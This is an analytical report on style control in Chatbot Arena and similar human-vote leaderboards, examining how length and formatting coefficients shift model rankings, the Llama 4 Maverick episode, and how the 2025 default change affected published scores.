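| Features in the fit | Length | List items | Headers | Bold passages |
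|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and formatting was secondary. The full fit clearly supports this, since a difference of one standard deviation in length is worth 43 points, while the same difference in list items is worth about 5.

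But formatting looks less trivial in the other two rows. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for list items more than tripled and the three formatting coefficients added up to 0.211, not far below the 0.267 for length alone. Long answers tend to have more lists and headers, so the formatting coefficients can pick up much of length's effect when length isn't in the fit. The full fit attributes most of the shared effect to length.

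Several models can share a rank because LMSYS did not separate models whose scores were too close to distinguish.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
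| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Both of the small models in the original puzzle fell, and Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4o-mini. Of the four models that held the top two places without style control, ChatGPT-4o stayed first and two experimental versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed second under all three corrections, but Grok-2 fell from second to fourth or fifth. Adjusting for formatting alone affected Claude 3 Opus far more than adjusting for length alone, probably because its answers had less formatting than its rivals' but weren't much shorter.

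With style control, Claude 3 Opus rose substantially in the overall ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained two places, but Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth. LMSYS wrote that all three had risen substantially. On hard prompts, Llama rose from 4th to 3rd, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to a shared 1st, and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th.

These changes in rank can exaggerate the changes in score. Scores in the middle of the table were close together, so a modest change could move a model up or down several places.

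### Arena's later coefficients and RSI Arena's

In April 2025 Arena, by then called LMArena, published new coefficients from a fit that also included emoji and the tone of the answers, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They were close to the 2024 values, and length still dominated. LMArena later checked how the coefficients had changed up to 25 July 2025 and called them "fairly stable".

The RSI Arena study is the closest outside comparison because it defined the same four features in the same way. The figures in brackets are its 95% confidence intervals, which Arena did not publish for its own coefficients.

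| Feature | Arena, August 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | RSI Arena, stage 1 (795 votes) | RSI Arena, stage 2 (1,096 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

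The missing intervals for Arena matter little, because they would probably be narrow. Ameli and colleagues had about 1.37 million Arena battles from around the time of the 2024 post. With that many votes, RSI Arena's stage 1 interval for length would narrow from about ±0.2 to about ±0.005, if uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, as it usually does. Chance alone would then be unlikely to explain the fall in Arena's length coefficient from 0.249 to 0.238. But the 2025 fit had extra features, which could have accounted for a little of the effect previously attributed to length.

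RSI Arena's intervals are so wide that both of its length coefficients are compatible with Arena's. In stage 1, length might have had no effect of its own. The two clearly disagree on list items, where both of RSI Arena's intervals lie wholly above Arena's figures. Bold passages seemed to matter a good deal in stage 1 and not at all in stage 2.

I would not read much into which formatting feature comes out ahead in so small a sample.

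These features overlap so much that a few votes can shift the credit from one to another, but their combined effect is steadier. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features would win 66% of the time with the stage 1 coefficients and 67% with the stage 2 coefficients. With Arena's 2024 coefficients, it would win 58% of the time.

The models probably account for part of the difference from Arena. In stage 1, the median answer was 61 tokens for the version trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 519 for the one trained by GPT-6 Astra. When answers vary this much, one standard deviation is a bigger difference in style, so it should have a bigger effect on the vote.

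In the raw votes from stage 1, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, which is consistent with the coefficients. Its share rose from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. These percentages are higher than the length coefficient alone would predict, because longer answers also had more formatting and often came from better models. Style control narrowed the range of scores among the ten agent-trained models from 365 points to 208. It lowered NVIDIA's model by 88 points and raised the terse DeepSeek-trained model by 91, though the DeepSeek-trained model still came last.

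### Two arenas that measure style differently

The data company Scale AI runs a rival leaderboard inside its own chat application, which occasionally prompts users to compare an answer from their current model with one from another model. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a Bradley–Terry fit with three style features: the raw difference in tokens, the difference in the number of Markdown elements of any kind, and the difference in loading time. A separate term accounts for any advantage of the model already in the conversation.

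Scale AI reported the effects as win rates and changes in rank, without coefficients or intervals. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If an answer's side of the screen doesn't affect the vote, about 13% of these votes were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the rest. Like RSI Arena's 72%, this figure is not adjusted for the strength of the models.

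Adjusting for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, both of which wrote unusually long answers. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text without Markdown, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone. With all three adjustments it was ninth again, because the other two offset that gain.

Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that a factor the fit leaves out could explain the pattern. Arena's four features do not include loading time.

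Compar:IA supplies far more votes than RSI Arena, and in its results, unlike Arena's, bold text had a larger effect than length. Zilinskas and colleagues first fitted five formatting features without length. Bold text had the strongest effect, with an increase of one standard deviation raising the odds of winning by 19.0% (95% interval 16.0 to 22.4%). They then added length and language measures such as readability and variety of vocabulary, using the 127,092 battles with complete data. The effect of bold text fell to 11.0% (8.8 to 13.6%), compared with 8.3% for length (5.7 to 10.6%). List items added only 1.7%, too little to distinguish from zero.

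In the same terms, Arena's 2024 coefficients correspond to a 28% increase in the odds for length and a 2% increase for bold text. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the raw difference between the answers instead of dividing it by the two answers' total. On their scale, fifty bold phrases against none counts for much more than one against none. Some of their language measures also overlap with length, which reduces the effect attributed to length. French voters may like bold text more, but the figures can't separate such a preference from the effects of the different methods.

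In all four arenas, longer and more heavily formatted answers tended to win. The estimates differ on how much of the advantage comes from length and how much from each kind of formatting, and they depend partly on which features researchers include in the fit and how they scale them. Anyone adjusting an arena's scores therefore has to estimate the coefficients from that arena's own votes, as RSI Arena did, and can't safely reuse Arena's coefficient of 0.249.

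## Whether style control separates style from substance

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the August 2024 post that launched style control, explains the method's purpose with two imaginary models. Model A writes good code and factual, unbiased answers, but it is terse. Model B is less accurate but gives long, flowery answers with attractive formatting. An ordinary Arena score doesn't distinguish votes won on substance from votes won on style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang expected that adding style features to the regression would bring each model's estimated strength closer to its "intrinsic ability".

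Anyone who reads a style-controlled score as a measure of substance accepts four premises:

1. Length, headers, bold text and lists capture the style that voters respond to.
2. These features carry no quality of their own.
3. They sway votes equally for every model and every prompt.
4. Once the fit has removed their effect, what remains is substance.

None of these is exactly true. A rough approximation can still produce a useful ranking, so it matters how large the errors are and which models' scores they lower.

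### Tone, vocabulary and tables

In April 2025 LMArena tried controlling for more features, in a version it called sentiment control. It counted the emoji in each answer and used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort the chatbot's tone into five classes from very negative to very positive. It then ran the regression twice, with and without length and formatting.

| Feature | Coefficient with length and formatting in the fit | Coefficient with only emoji and tone in the fit |
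|---|---|---|
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Voters preferred cheerful answers, and emoji made almost no difference once the fit included tone. The length coefficient was still more than five times the largest tone coefficient. Even so, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell when the extra features were added, and Claude 3.7 rose.

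The raw win rates look more dramatic, but they don't adjust for length or for which models wrote the answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena attributes this last result to some users asking a chatbot to make fun of them and being disappointed when it holds back. If so, the users in those battles asked for the nasty tone, which makes it hard to say whether the tone is style or substance.

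The standard version of style control still has four features, none of which covers emoji, tone or vocabulary. Zilinskas and colleagues measured vocabulary variety as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 tokens, which hardly depends on an answer's length. In their French data, a one-standard-deviation increase in variety raised the odds of winning by 16.8%, more than either bold text or length did in the same fit.

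*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found two more candidates in about 242,000 Arena battles from 2024 and 2025. Voters strongly disliked answers full of tentative phrases such as "this might help" and "you could try". Models also differed in how often they used tables: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini included them in roughly 30 to 40% of answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24%, and Anthropic's models almost never. Arena's formatting features account for tables only through the tokens they add.

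Some models' ranks depend heavily on how many features the adjustment includes. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting alone, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places and GPT-5.3 rose 18. When they added length and language measures, gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. With this fuller adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten places or more.

A short list does have advantages. Anyone can count headers and check the result, whereas tone has to be judged by another model. The longer list also raised the share of battles that Zilinskas and colleagues' fit classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. And varied vocabulary may not be style, since a specific answer about medicine will use more different words than a vague one. In general, adjusting for more features is more likely to remove some of the content along with the style.

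### When the longer answer is the better one

Li and colleagues themselves gave the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes a model's answer longer and may also make it better. In that case, longer answers win votes partly because they are better.

In the earlier example of Ash and Birch, the longer answer won 56.25% of the time whichever model wrote it, and style control removed Ash's whole 26-point lead. That correction was right if voters simply like long answers.

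Now suppose that voters care only about correctness, and that the longer answer is longer because it shows its working. Answers with working are right 80% of the time, and answers without it 67.5% of the time. If only one answer is right, the voter picks it; otherwise she picks at random. The longer answer's win rate is then 50% plus half the difference between 80% and 67.5%, which is again 56.25%.

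| | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers, with working | 1,600 | 400 |
| Right answers among these | 1,280 | 320 |
| Shorter answers, without working | 400 | 1,600 |
| Right answers among these | 270 | 1,080 |
| Right answers in total | 1,550 | 1,400 |

Ash is right 150 times more often than Birch, so it deserves its 26 points. Style control still removes all of them, because the expected votes are exactly the same as before. More battles of the same kind wouldn't help tell the two cases apart. That would require knowing how the same answer would have fared at a different length, which ordinary votes don't measure.

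The regression offers some protection because it accounts for each model's overall strength, so if good models tend to write long answers, their wins aren't simply credited to length. In Zilinskas and colleagues' data, a lead of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning before they accounted for which model wrote each answer, and 11.0% higher odds afterwards. The regression can't remove differences in quality between answers by the same model, which could bias the length coefficient in either direction. A model's longer answers might be better because they contain more useful content, or worse because the model rambles when it lacks the answer.

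If style control mostly removed bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that have right answers. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks. The table shows the two with the most models in common. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is identical.

| Benchmark | Models | Unadjusted ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
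|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond, a science test | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and the fuller adjustment lowered it on six. These differences could be due to chance. For the Epoch index, the 95% interval for the fuller adjustment's effect is −0.199 to +0.005. I take this as weak evidence that the fuller adjustment removes some of the effect of quality from the ratings, and as no evidence that either adjustment brings the ranking closer to the models' ability.

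The comparison also leaves out some of the models that style control moves most. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning style control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the order with style control more believable, but neither model had a matching entry in the Epoch index. For two models that did have entries, style control moved the ranking further from the index's order. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores well above the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on the index, but it ranked ten places below it without style control and fifteen places below with it.

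A case from the RSI Arena study by Huang and colleagues can also be read in two ways. After the agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash received people's votes on its terse first-stage model, it trained the model further, and the median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. The model's style-controlled score rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's own version to 35 points below.

A perfect adjustment would give no credit for length itself. Either the longer answers were much better, which is easy to believe of a model that used to stop after 61 tokens, or the adjustment removed too little of the effect of length. The benchmarks don't show which explanation is right, because changes in benchmark results had no clear relation to changes in human ratings across the ten models.

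### Experiments with altered answers

An experiment can change one property of an answer and test whether people's choices change, which ordinary votes can't do. Wu and Aji (2023) came close to this in *Style Over Substance*. They took 40 general questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, three had factual errors of increasing severity, and two had spelling or grammar mistakes. They checked the answers by hand and corrected those that didn't follow the plan.

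Showing every pair of versions in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. A crowd of 377 paid workers judged all of them, and 20 experts with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji then calculated Elo ratings as if each version were a model:

| Version of the answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,091 | 970 | 1,162 | 1,029 |
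| One minor factual error | 1,074 | 1,002 | 1,137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1,032 | 952 | 1,024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1,025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1,041 | 941 | 1,138 | 986 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1,015 | 921 | 1,108 | 855 |

In the crowd's votes, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while filling it with major errors lowered it by only 66. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The ratings imply that the crowd would choose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one about 58% of the time. In the experts' votes, the shorter answer lost a similar amount, 133 points, but the one with major errors lost 270. The expert figures are rough, since each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

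These results support the worry behind style control, because ordinary readers gave more weight to length than to accuracy. But they don't show that length is only a matter of style. A correct answer of 100 words has room for more advice than one of 50, and the experts, who did notice errors, also preferred the longer version in every row. Wu and Aji point out that they had asked the judges to consider the level of detail, so some preference for length was to be expected.

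Newer studies also found length almost impossible to change alone. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cut answers at sentence boundaries to match the lengths of a second set, which had been rewritten in a different style. The lengths typically differed by only 16 characters, but the cuts kept the confident openings and removed the later parts, where the answers qualified their claims or asked the user a question. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that when models were told to be concise, their answers also seemed less expert, winning only 25.6% of comparisons on that quality.

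Tone may be easier to isolate. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people used either a friendly chatbot or a direct one. The friendly one averaged 3.79 on the study's preference measure and the direct one 3.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.427). This result is compatible with LMArena's finding that cheerful answers win, because people who see only one chatbot can't compare its tone with another's.

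Formatting would be the easiest feature to test. Arena could show some voters an answer with bold text and headers, and show others the same words as plain paragraphs. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they looked forward to running randomised trials of length and Markdown. Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending such an experiment to arenas in September 2026.

### One coefficient for every prompt

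Style control makes the same adjustment for a given difference in style, whatever the user asked. In the French data, the effect of bold text varied by subject. A lead of one standard deviation in bold text raised the odds of winning by 63.7% on politics and government, 15.0% on education, and 22.3% across all subjects. That equals about 86 rating points on politics and 24 on education, but a single coefficient would deduct about 35 for both. The estimates for smaller subjects are imprecise, so the exact order of subjects isn't very reliable.

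The effects of formatting also seem to depend on the task. Bold text raised the odds by 38.9% on requests for advice and by 26.7% on requests for explanations. The estimate for translations was negative, though not reliably so. Code blocks raised the odds by 13.1% on programming tasks and lowered them by 6.1% on writing tasks, and these effects roughly cancelled out overall. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted prompts into tasks with unvalidated keyword rules, and they call this analysis exploratory.

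They also found that extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among shorter answers but by only 6.3% among longer ones. Arena's length scaling already accounts for some of this difference.

Caoui found similar variation in Arena's own votes, using a model from economics in which tastes can differ between prompts and between users. Complex language helped answers on mathematics and coding but hurt answers to most requests for practical guidance. Formatting helped most when people were looking for information or guidance. Users' tastes also differed substantially, mainly in style, meaning the length, formatting, readability and tone they wanted in an answer.

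An average coefficient is less harmful than these differences suggest. Arena assigns prompts at random, so each model gets a similar mix of politics and translation. If a model uses the same amount of bold text everywhere, the adjustment will be too small on some prompts and too large on others, and the errors should largely cancel out. A model that uses bold text only where readers want it will gain more votes from it than the average coefficient takes away, so part of the gain will remain in its score. That seems fair, since knowing when to use a list is a skill.

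Fitting each category separately would remove some of the remaining error, but not the error that comes from differences between users who ask the same kind of question. LMArena published a breakdown of its style coefficients by category in July 2025.

### Llama 4 Maverick and what remains after the adjustment

Even after a perfect adjustment for length and formatting, scores would reflect more than substance. In Wu and Aji's study, the ratings from the crowd's votes imply that a correct 100-word answer would beat a 100-word answer with major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts. Style control would have had nothing to correct between answers of equal length, so a score based on the crowd's votes would still give little credit for being right.

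A dispute over Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model Meta had just released, tested style control in April 2025. Meta's announcement reported that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1,417 on LMArena, which put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the version people could download was a different one, and users soon noticed that it lacked the chatty, emoji-filled manner of the version on the leaderboard.

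According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), turning on style control moved the experimental version from second place to fifth, with 1,307 points. On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with a lot of emoji. LMArena said that Meta had not met its expectations and should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. It also added the public version, which Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes as more concise, and by 12 April that version ranked 32nd. LMArena changed its rules as well, to reinforce what its statement, quoted by Willison, calls "fair, reproducible evaluations".

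If the two versions had differed only in length and formatting, style control should have put them close together. It moved the experimental version down three places to fifth, while the public version ranked 32nd. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the 32nd place probably comes from the leaderboard without style control, then the default, and style control would probably have helped the public version, which was more concise. The Decoder also noted that score differences between models were often marginal, so a small gap in points could span many places. Even so, the four features are unlikely to account for most of the difference.

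Tone accounts for some of the rest, since controlling for sentiment also lowered the experimental version's score. Other stylistic habits that voters like but nobody measured may explain more of it, or the experimental version may have given more helpful answers in conversation, but the votes don't show which.

The Maverick episode shows that a fixed list of features is a weak defence against a developer who trains a model to win votes. Such training rewards whatever voters like, whether or not it is on the list. Arena also lets all developers test several variants before release, so they can see how each one does. Style control works better against models that have picked up a wordy or ornate style for other reasons. LMArena exposed the Maverick problem by rating the public model too.

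### The case for the uncontrolled score

Style can be part of what makes an answer useful, although this report has so far treated it as a nuisance to remove. For a person who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday, a day-by-day plan is more useful than the same plan in one block of text. She would have good reason to choose it, and her vote counts toward the uncontrolled score with no adjustment for style.

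Some evidence suggests that layout helps readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Schneider and colleagues, which combined 103 studies with 12,201 participants. Headings, emphasis and similar cues in teaching materials helped people remember and apply the content, and reduced the effort they reported. The participants were learning from a single text, not choosing between two, but the finding makes it hard to dismiss a preference for headings as a bias.

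Caoui estimated the dollar value of such preferences by combining Arena votes with a survey-based estimate that the average American user got $98 of value a month from language models in 2024. By July 2025, better models had added $37 to $53 a month. Improvements in what Caoui calls model intelligence accounted for 61% of the gain. The remaining 39% (roughly $15 to $21 a month) came from attributes such as tone, readability and formatting. These attributes accounted for less of the gain in coding (29%) and more in practical guidance (44 to 47%). The dollar amounts depend heavily on the survey and on assumptions about how people choose a chatbot. Still, a ranking that leaves out this part of the value will be a poor guide to which model people enjoy using.

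However, a vote in a battle may overstate how much people value formatting in the long run. In the French data, a lead of one standard deviation in bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when users voted after a single exchange, but by only 3.1% when they voted after a longer conversation. The effect of varied vocabulary fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways. But one would expect this pattern if bold text made a good first impression and then mattered less as people learned more about the models.

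As long as extra bullet points win votes, the uncontrolled score also gives developers a reason to add them. This incentive is a reason to prefer the style-controlled score even if that score doesn't measure substance. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the average answer in Caoui's two samples doubled in length and went from about 6 bold passages to 18 and from 5 bullet points to 14.5. Arena's scoring can't account for the whole increase, because the samples contain different models and developers had other reasons to make answers longer.

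Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and explaining what the adjustment removes. The gap between a model's two positions shows how much its rank depends on presentation. The uncontrolled ranking is probably the better starting point for someone choosing a chat assistant whose answers they will read every day. A company that feeds a model's answers into another program gains nothing from bold text, so it should give more weight to the style-controlled ranking.

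## The 2025 change of default and its effect on past scores

For about nine months after LMSYS introduced style control, the leaderboard showed the uncontrolled ranking by default, and visitors had to switch style control on. In May 2025 LMArena made style-controlled scores the default on the text leaderboard, and they have remained the default since.

### When the default changed, and the missing explanation

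No announcement gives the exact day of the change, but several documents narrow it down. LMArena's experiment with emoji and tone, published on 22 April 2025, still used "Overall" for the uncontrolled ranking and treated style control as a separate ranking. Huang and colleagues write in the RSI Arena study that style control has been the default view since May 2025. Accrue's *Will Company I have the top AI model on September 30?* (2025) reproduces the rules of a prediction market, open by September, that settled bets by the text leaderboard at its default setting, which the rules define as style control on.

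LMArena relaunched its site with a new interface on 27 May 2025 (LMArena, 2025). The default may well have changed with the interface, but an open beta of the new site was already running, so some visitors could have seen the change earlier.

LMArena does not appear to have published its reasons for changing the default. In its relaunch post, LMArena praised style control for showing how preferences differ once style is filtered out, but did not mention a new default. The list of blog posts that LMArena (2025) had online on 3 June includes no separate post about the change, and Arena's public changelog starts only on 14 July. In 2024, Li and colleagues argued that style control lets people see the effects of style and content separately, which is a good reason to offer both rankings but doesn't settle which should be the default. The change came about a month after the dispute over Llama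 4 Maverick, but the timing alone is not evidence of a motive.

### A new default, a recalculated history and a joined chart

The change of default affected which scores the site shows first, but LMArena went on calculating the uncontrolled scores. Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy of the leaderboard from 12 June 2025, still sorts the models by uncontrolled rank and puts the style-controlled rank in the next column. LMArena had also kept its old site online. If a model seemed to drop ten places overnight, the reader might have been comparing its rank on one list with its rank on the other.

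Style control can be applied to votes cast before it existed, as long as the answers are still on file. The *AI Index*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), now uses such scores. The charts in the *AI Index Report 2026* are labeled "Style Control On" and begin in May 2023, fifteen months before LMSYS introduced the method, so at least the early scores must have been calculated afterwards. The *AI Index Report 2026* gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 1,322 for May 2023, while LMSYS gave the same model 1,201 in December of that year.

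The third possibility, and the one most likely to mislead, is a chart that follows uncontrolled scores up to the change of default and style-controlled ones after it. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) took its scores from the leaderboard when the uncontrolled ranking was still the default. Combining its figures for February 2025 with the 2026 edition's figures for March 2026 gives too much progress:

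| Best model from | February 2025, 2025 edition | February 2025, 2026 edition | March 2026, 2026 edition | Gain across the two editions | Gain within the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,385 | 1,405 | 1,503 | 118 | 98 |
| China | 1,362 | 1,400 | 1,464 | 102 | 64 |
| DeepSeek | 1,362 | 1,400 | 1,424 | 62 | 24 |

DeepSeek's apparent gain over the year more than doubles if the method changes halfway through the chart. The smaller figures also have problems, but they come from one series.

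### How every score can move without a new vote

The example of the three invented models shows how style control can shift a whole leaderboard. In the first version, Ash and Cedar are never matched against each other, and Cedar is the anchor at 1,114 points.

Now suppose that Birch's answers are always twice as long as Cedar's, Ash's are always twice as long as Birch's, and the formatting is identical. If the length coefficient comes from the rest of the leaderboard, doubling the length is worth 43 points, as in the earlier calculation.

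Style control cuts Birch's lead over Cedar from 191 points to 148 and Ash's lead over Birch from 70 to 27, a drop of 43 points in each case.

| Model | Without style control | With style control, Cedar as anchor | With style control, Ash as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1,375 | 1,289 | 1,375 |
| Birch | 1,305 | 1,262 | 1,348 |
| Cedar | 1,114 | 1,114 | 1,201 |

With Cedar as the anchor, Ash loses 86 points and Birch loses 43, although the votes are the same. The gap between them shrinks, which is the correction style control is meant to make. Both scores fall because Cedar's is fixed. Cedar writes the shortest answers, so the adjustment improves its position relative to the other two, which can only happen if their scores drop.

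If Ash were the anchor, fixed at its old score of 1,375, Birch's and Cedar's scores would both rise, but the gaps between the three models would stay the same. Ash's 86-point drop under style control therefore means little unless one also knows how Birch's and Cedar's scores changed.

Scores can shift without changing the gap between two models. If Ash and Birch wrote answers of the same length, both twice as long as Cedar's, each would lose 43 points and Ash would still lead Birch by 70.

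RSI Arena fixes the average score at 1,000 instead of using an anchor, so any fall in one score must be balanced by a rise elsewhere. Applying style control to the same 795 votes from its first stage lowered the score of NVIDIA's own model from 1,182 to 1,095 and that of the model trained by GPT-6 Astra from 1,161 to 1,094. Most of the drop was common to both models, but NVIDIA's lead shrank from 21 points to one.

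On Arena's own leaderboard in April 2025, style control lowered the experimental Llama 4 Maverick's score by 110 points but its rank by only three places, so many of the models around it must have lost a lot of points too.

LMArena almost certainly raised the level of its style-controlled scores at some point between April and October 2025, perhaps by changing the anchor or its fixed value, though the changelog has no entry about this. In the April snapshot, fifth place with style control was worth 1,307. On 17 October, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* gave GPT-4.5 a default score of 1,441 and a version of ChatGPT-4o dated 26 March 2025 a score of 1,440. Both models are older than the April snapshot, and new votes are very unlikely to have raised their scores that much.

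### The leaderboard of 12 June 2025, with and without style control

Cherry Studio's copy lists the ranks of 203 models on a single day, both with and without style control. It includes only the uncontrolled scores, so the effect of style control can be measured in ranks but not in points.

The median model moved five places up or down. Ten models kept their rank, and 53, about a quarter, moved at least ten places. An xAI model fell the most, from 12th to 44th, and an Anthropic model rose the most, from 80th to 52nd.

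Whether a model rose or fell depended heavily on who made it. A positive median in this table means that the developer's models tended to rise when style control was on.

| Developer | Models | Rose | Fell | Unchanged | Median change in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | +16.5 |
| OpenAI | 22 | 19 | 3 | 0 | +4.5 |
| Mistral AI | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Google | 26 | 13 | 10 | 3 | +0.5 |
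| Meta | 16 | 6 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| Alibaba | 17 | 7 | 9 | 1 | −3 |
| xAI | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −10 |
| Amazon | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −10.5 |

The results for xAI and Amazon are weak evidence because they rest on only four models each. Anthropic's result is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with Li and colleagues' finding in August 2024 that Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both rose.

A company's average can hide differences between its higher- and lower-ranked models. Ten of OpenAI's models were in the top 30 without style control, and none of them moved by more than seven places. Its large rises were among lower-ranked models, including rises of 15 to 22 places for four models with a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. Older models often wrote shorter and plainer answers, which may explain these rises, but age can't be the only factor because five Meta models under the Llama 2 licence all fell.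 Google's record was even overall, but eight of its 12 models in the top 50 fell and only one rose, while most of its lower-ranked models gained.

The choice of ranking mattered less at the very top than these figures suggest. Google had the first two places either way, although an OpenAI model drew level with the second. The clearest change was for Anthropic, which had no model in the top ten without style control and two with it, in fifth and ninth place.

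A model's change in rank is only a rough guide to its change in score. The xAI model that fell from 12th to 44th had an uncontrolled score of 1,361, and the models around 44th place had about 1,295. If scores were spread about as widely with style control as without, the xAI model lost roughly 65 points relative to the other models. By the same method, the Anthropic model that rose from 80th to 52nd gained only about 30 points.

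Readers can now calculate the changes in points from a public dataset that Arena released in spring 2026. It contains the full history of Arena's published leaderboards, with separate style-controlled and uncontrolled versions for text, vision, search and document questions. Each entry has a publication date, which is useful to check before pairing two tables because the versions have not always been in sync. A user of the dataset, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the top ten on the site but missing from the data. Arena's maintainer then updated the data by hand.

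### February 2025 in two editions of the AI Index

The two editions of the *AI Index* disagree about which American model was ahead in February 2025, and by how much it led the best Chinese one:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Top US model | a Google model, 1,385 | OpenAI's o1, 1,405 |
| Top Chinese model | a DeepSeek model, 1,362 | DeepSeek-R1, 1,400 |
| Gap | 23 points | 5 points |

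This disagreement is small in terms of votes, since a 23-point lead means an expected win rate of 53.3% and a 5-point lead means 50.7%. It has a larger effect on accounts of the American lead. In 2025 Stanford HAI reported that the lead had narrowed to 1.70%. A year later it wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had "briefly matched" the top US model that month, and in another passage that DeepSeek had surpassed the American systems, although R1 was five points behind in Stanford HAI's own figures.

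The percentages are best ignored, because they divide the gap by a score whose level is arbitrary.

The rise of DeepSeek's R1 from 1,362 to 1,400 is weak evidence of the effect of style control, because the level of the style-controlled scores had almost certainly moved in the meantime. The uncontrolled level was not fixed either. On 12 June 2025 the copy showed two DeepSeek models under the MIT licence, R1's licence, with uncontrolled scores of 1,371 and 1,382. Whichever of them was R1, its uncontrolled score had risen by 9 or 20 points since February. None of the twelve Mistral models in that copy had a score of 1,114, the value at which the anchor was supposed to be fixed.

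The gap between two models is more informative than their scores, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged. The 2025 edition put OpenAI's best model at 1,366, so o1 scored no higher than that and was at least 19 points behind Google's best model. In the 2026 edition, o1 was the leading US model, so Google's best was level with it or behind. Google's lead over DeepSeek's model also fell from 23 points to at most five. The gap between o1 and DeepSeek's model hardly had to change. Nearly all of the difference between the editions comes from Google's model losing at least 18 points relative to both.

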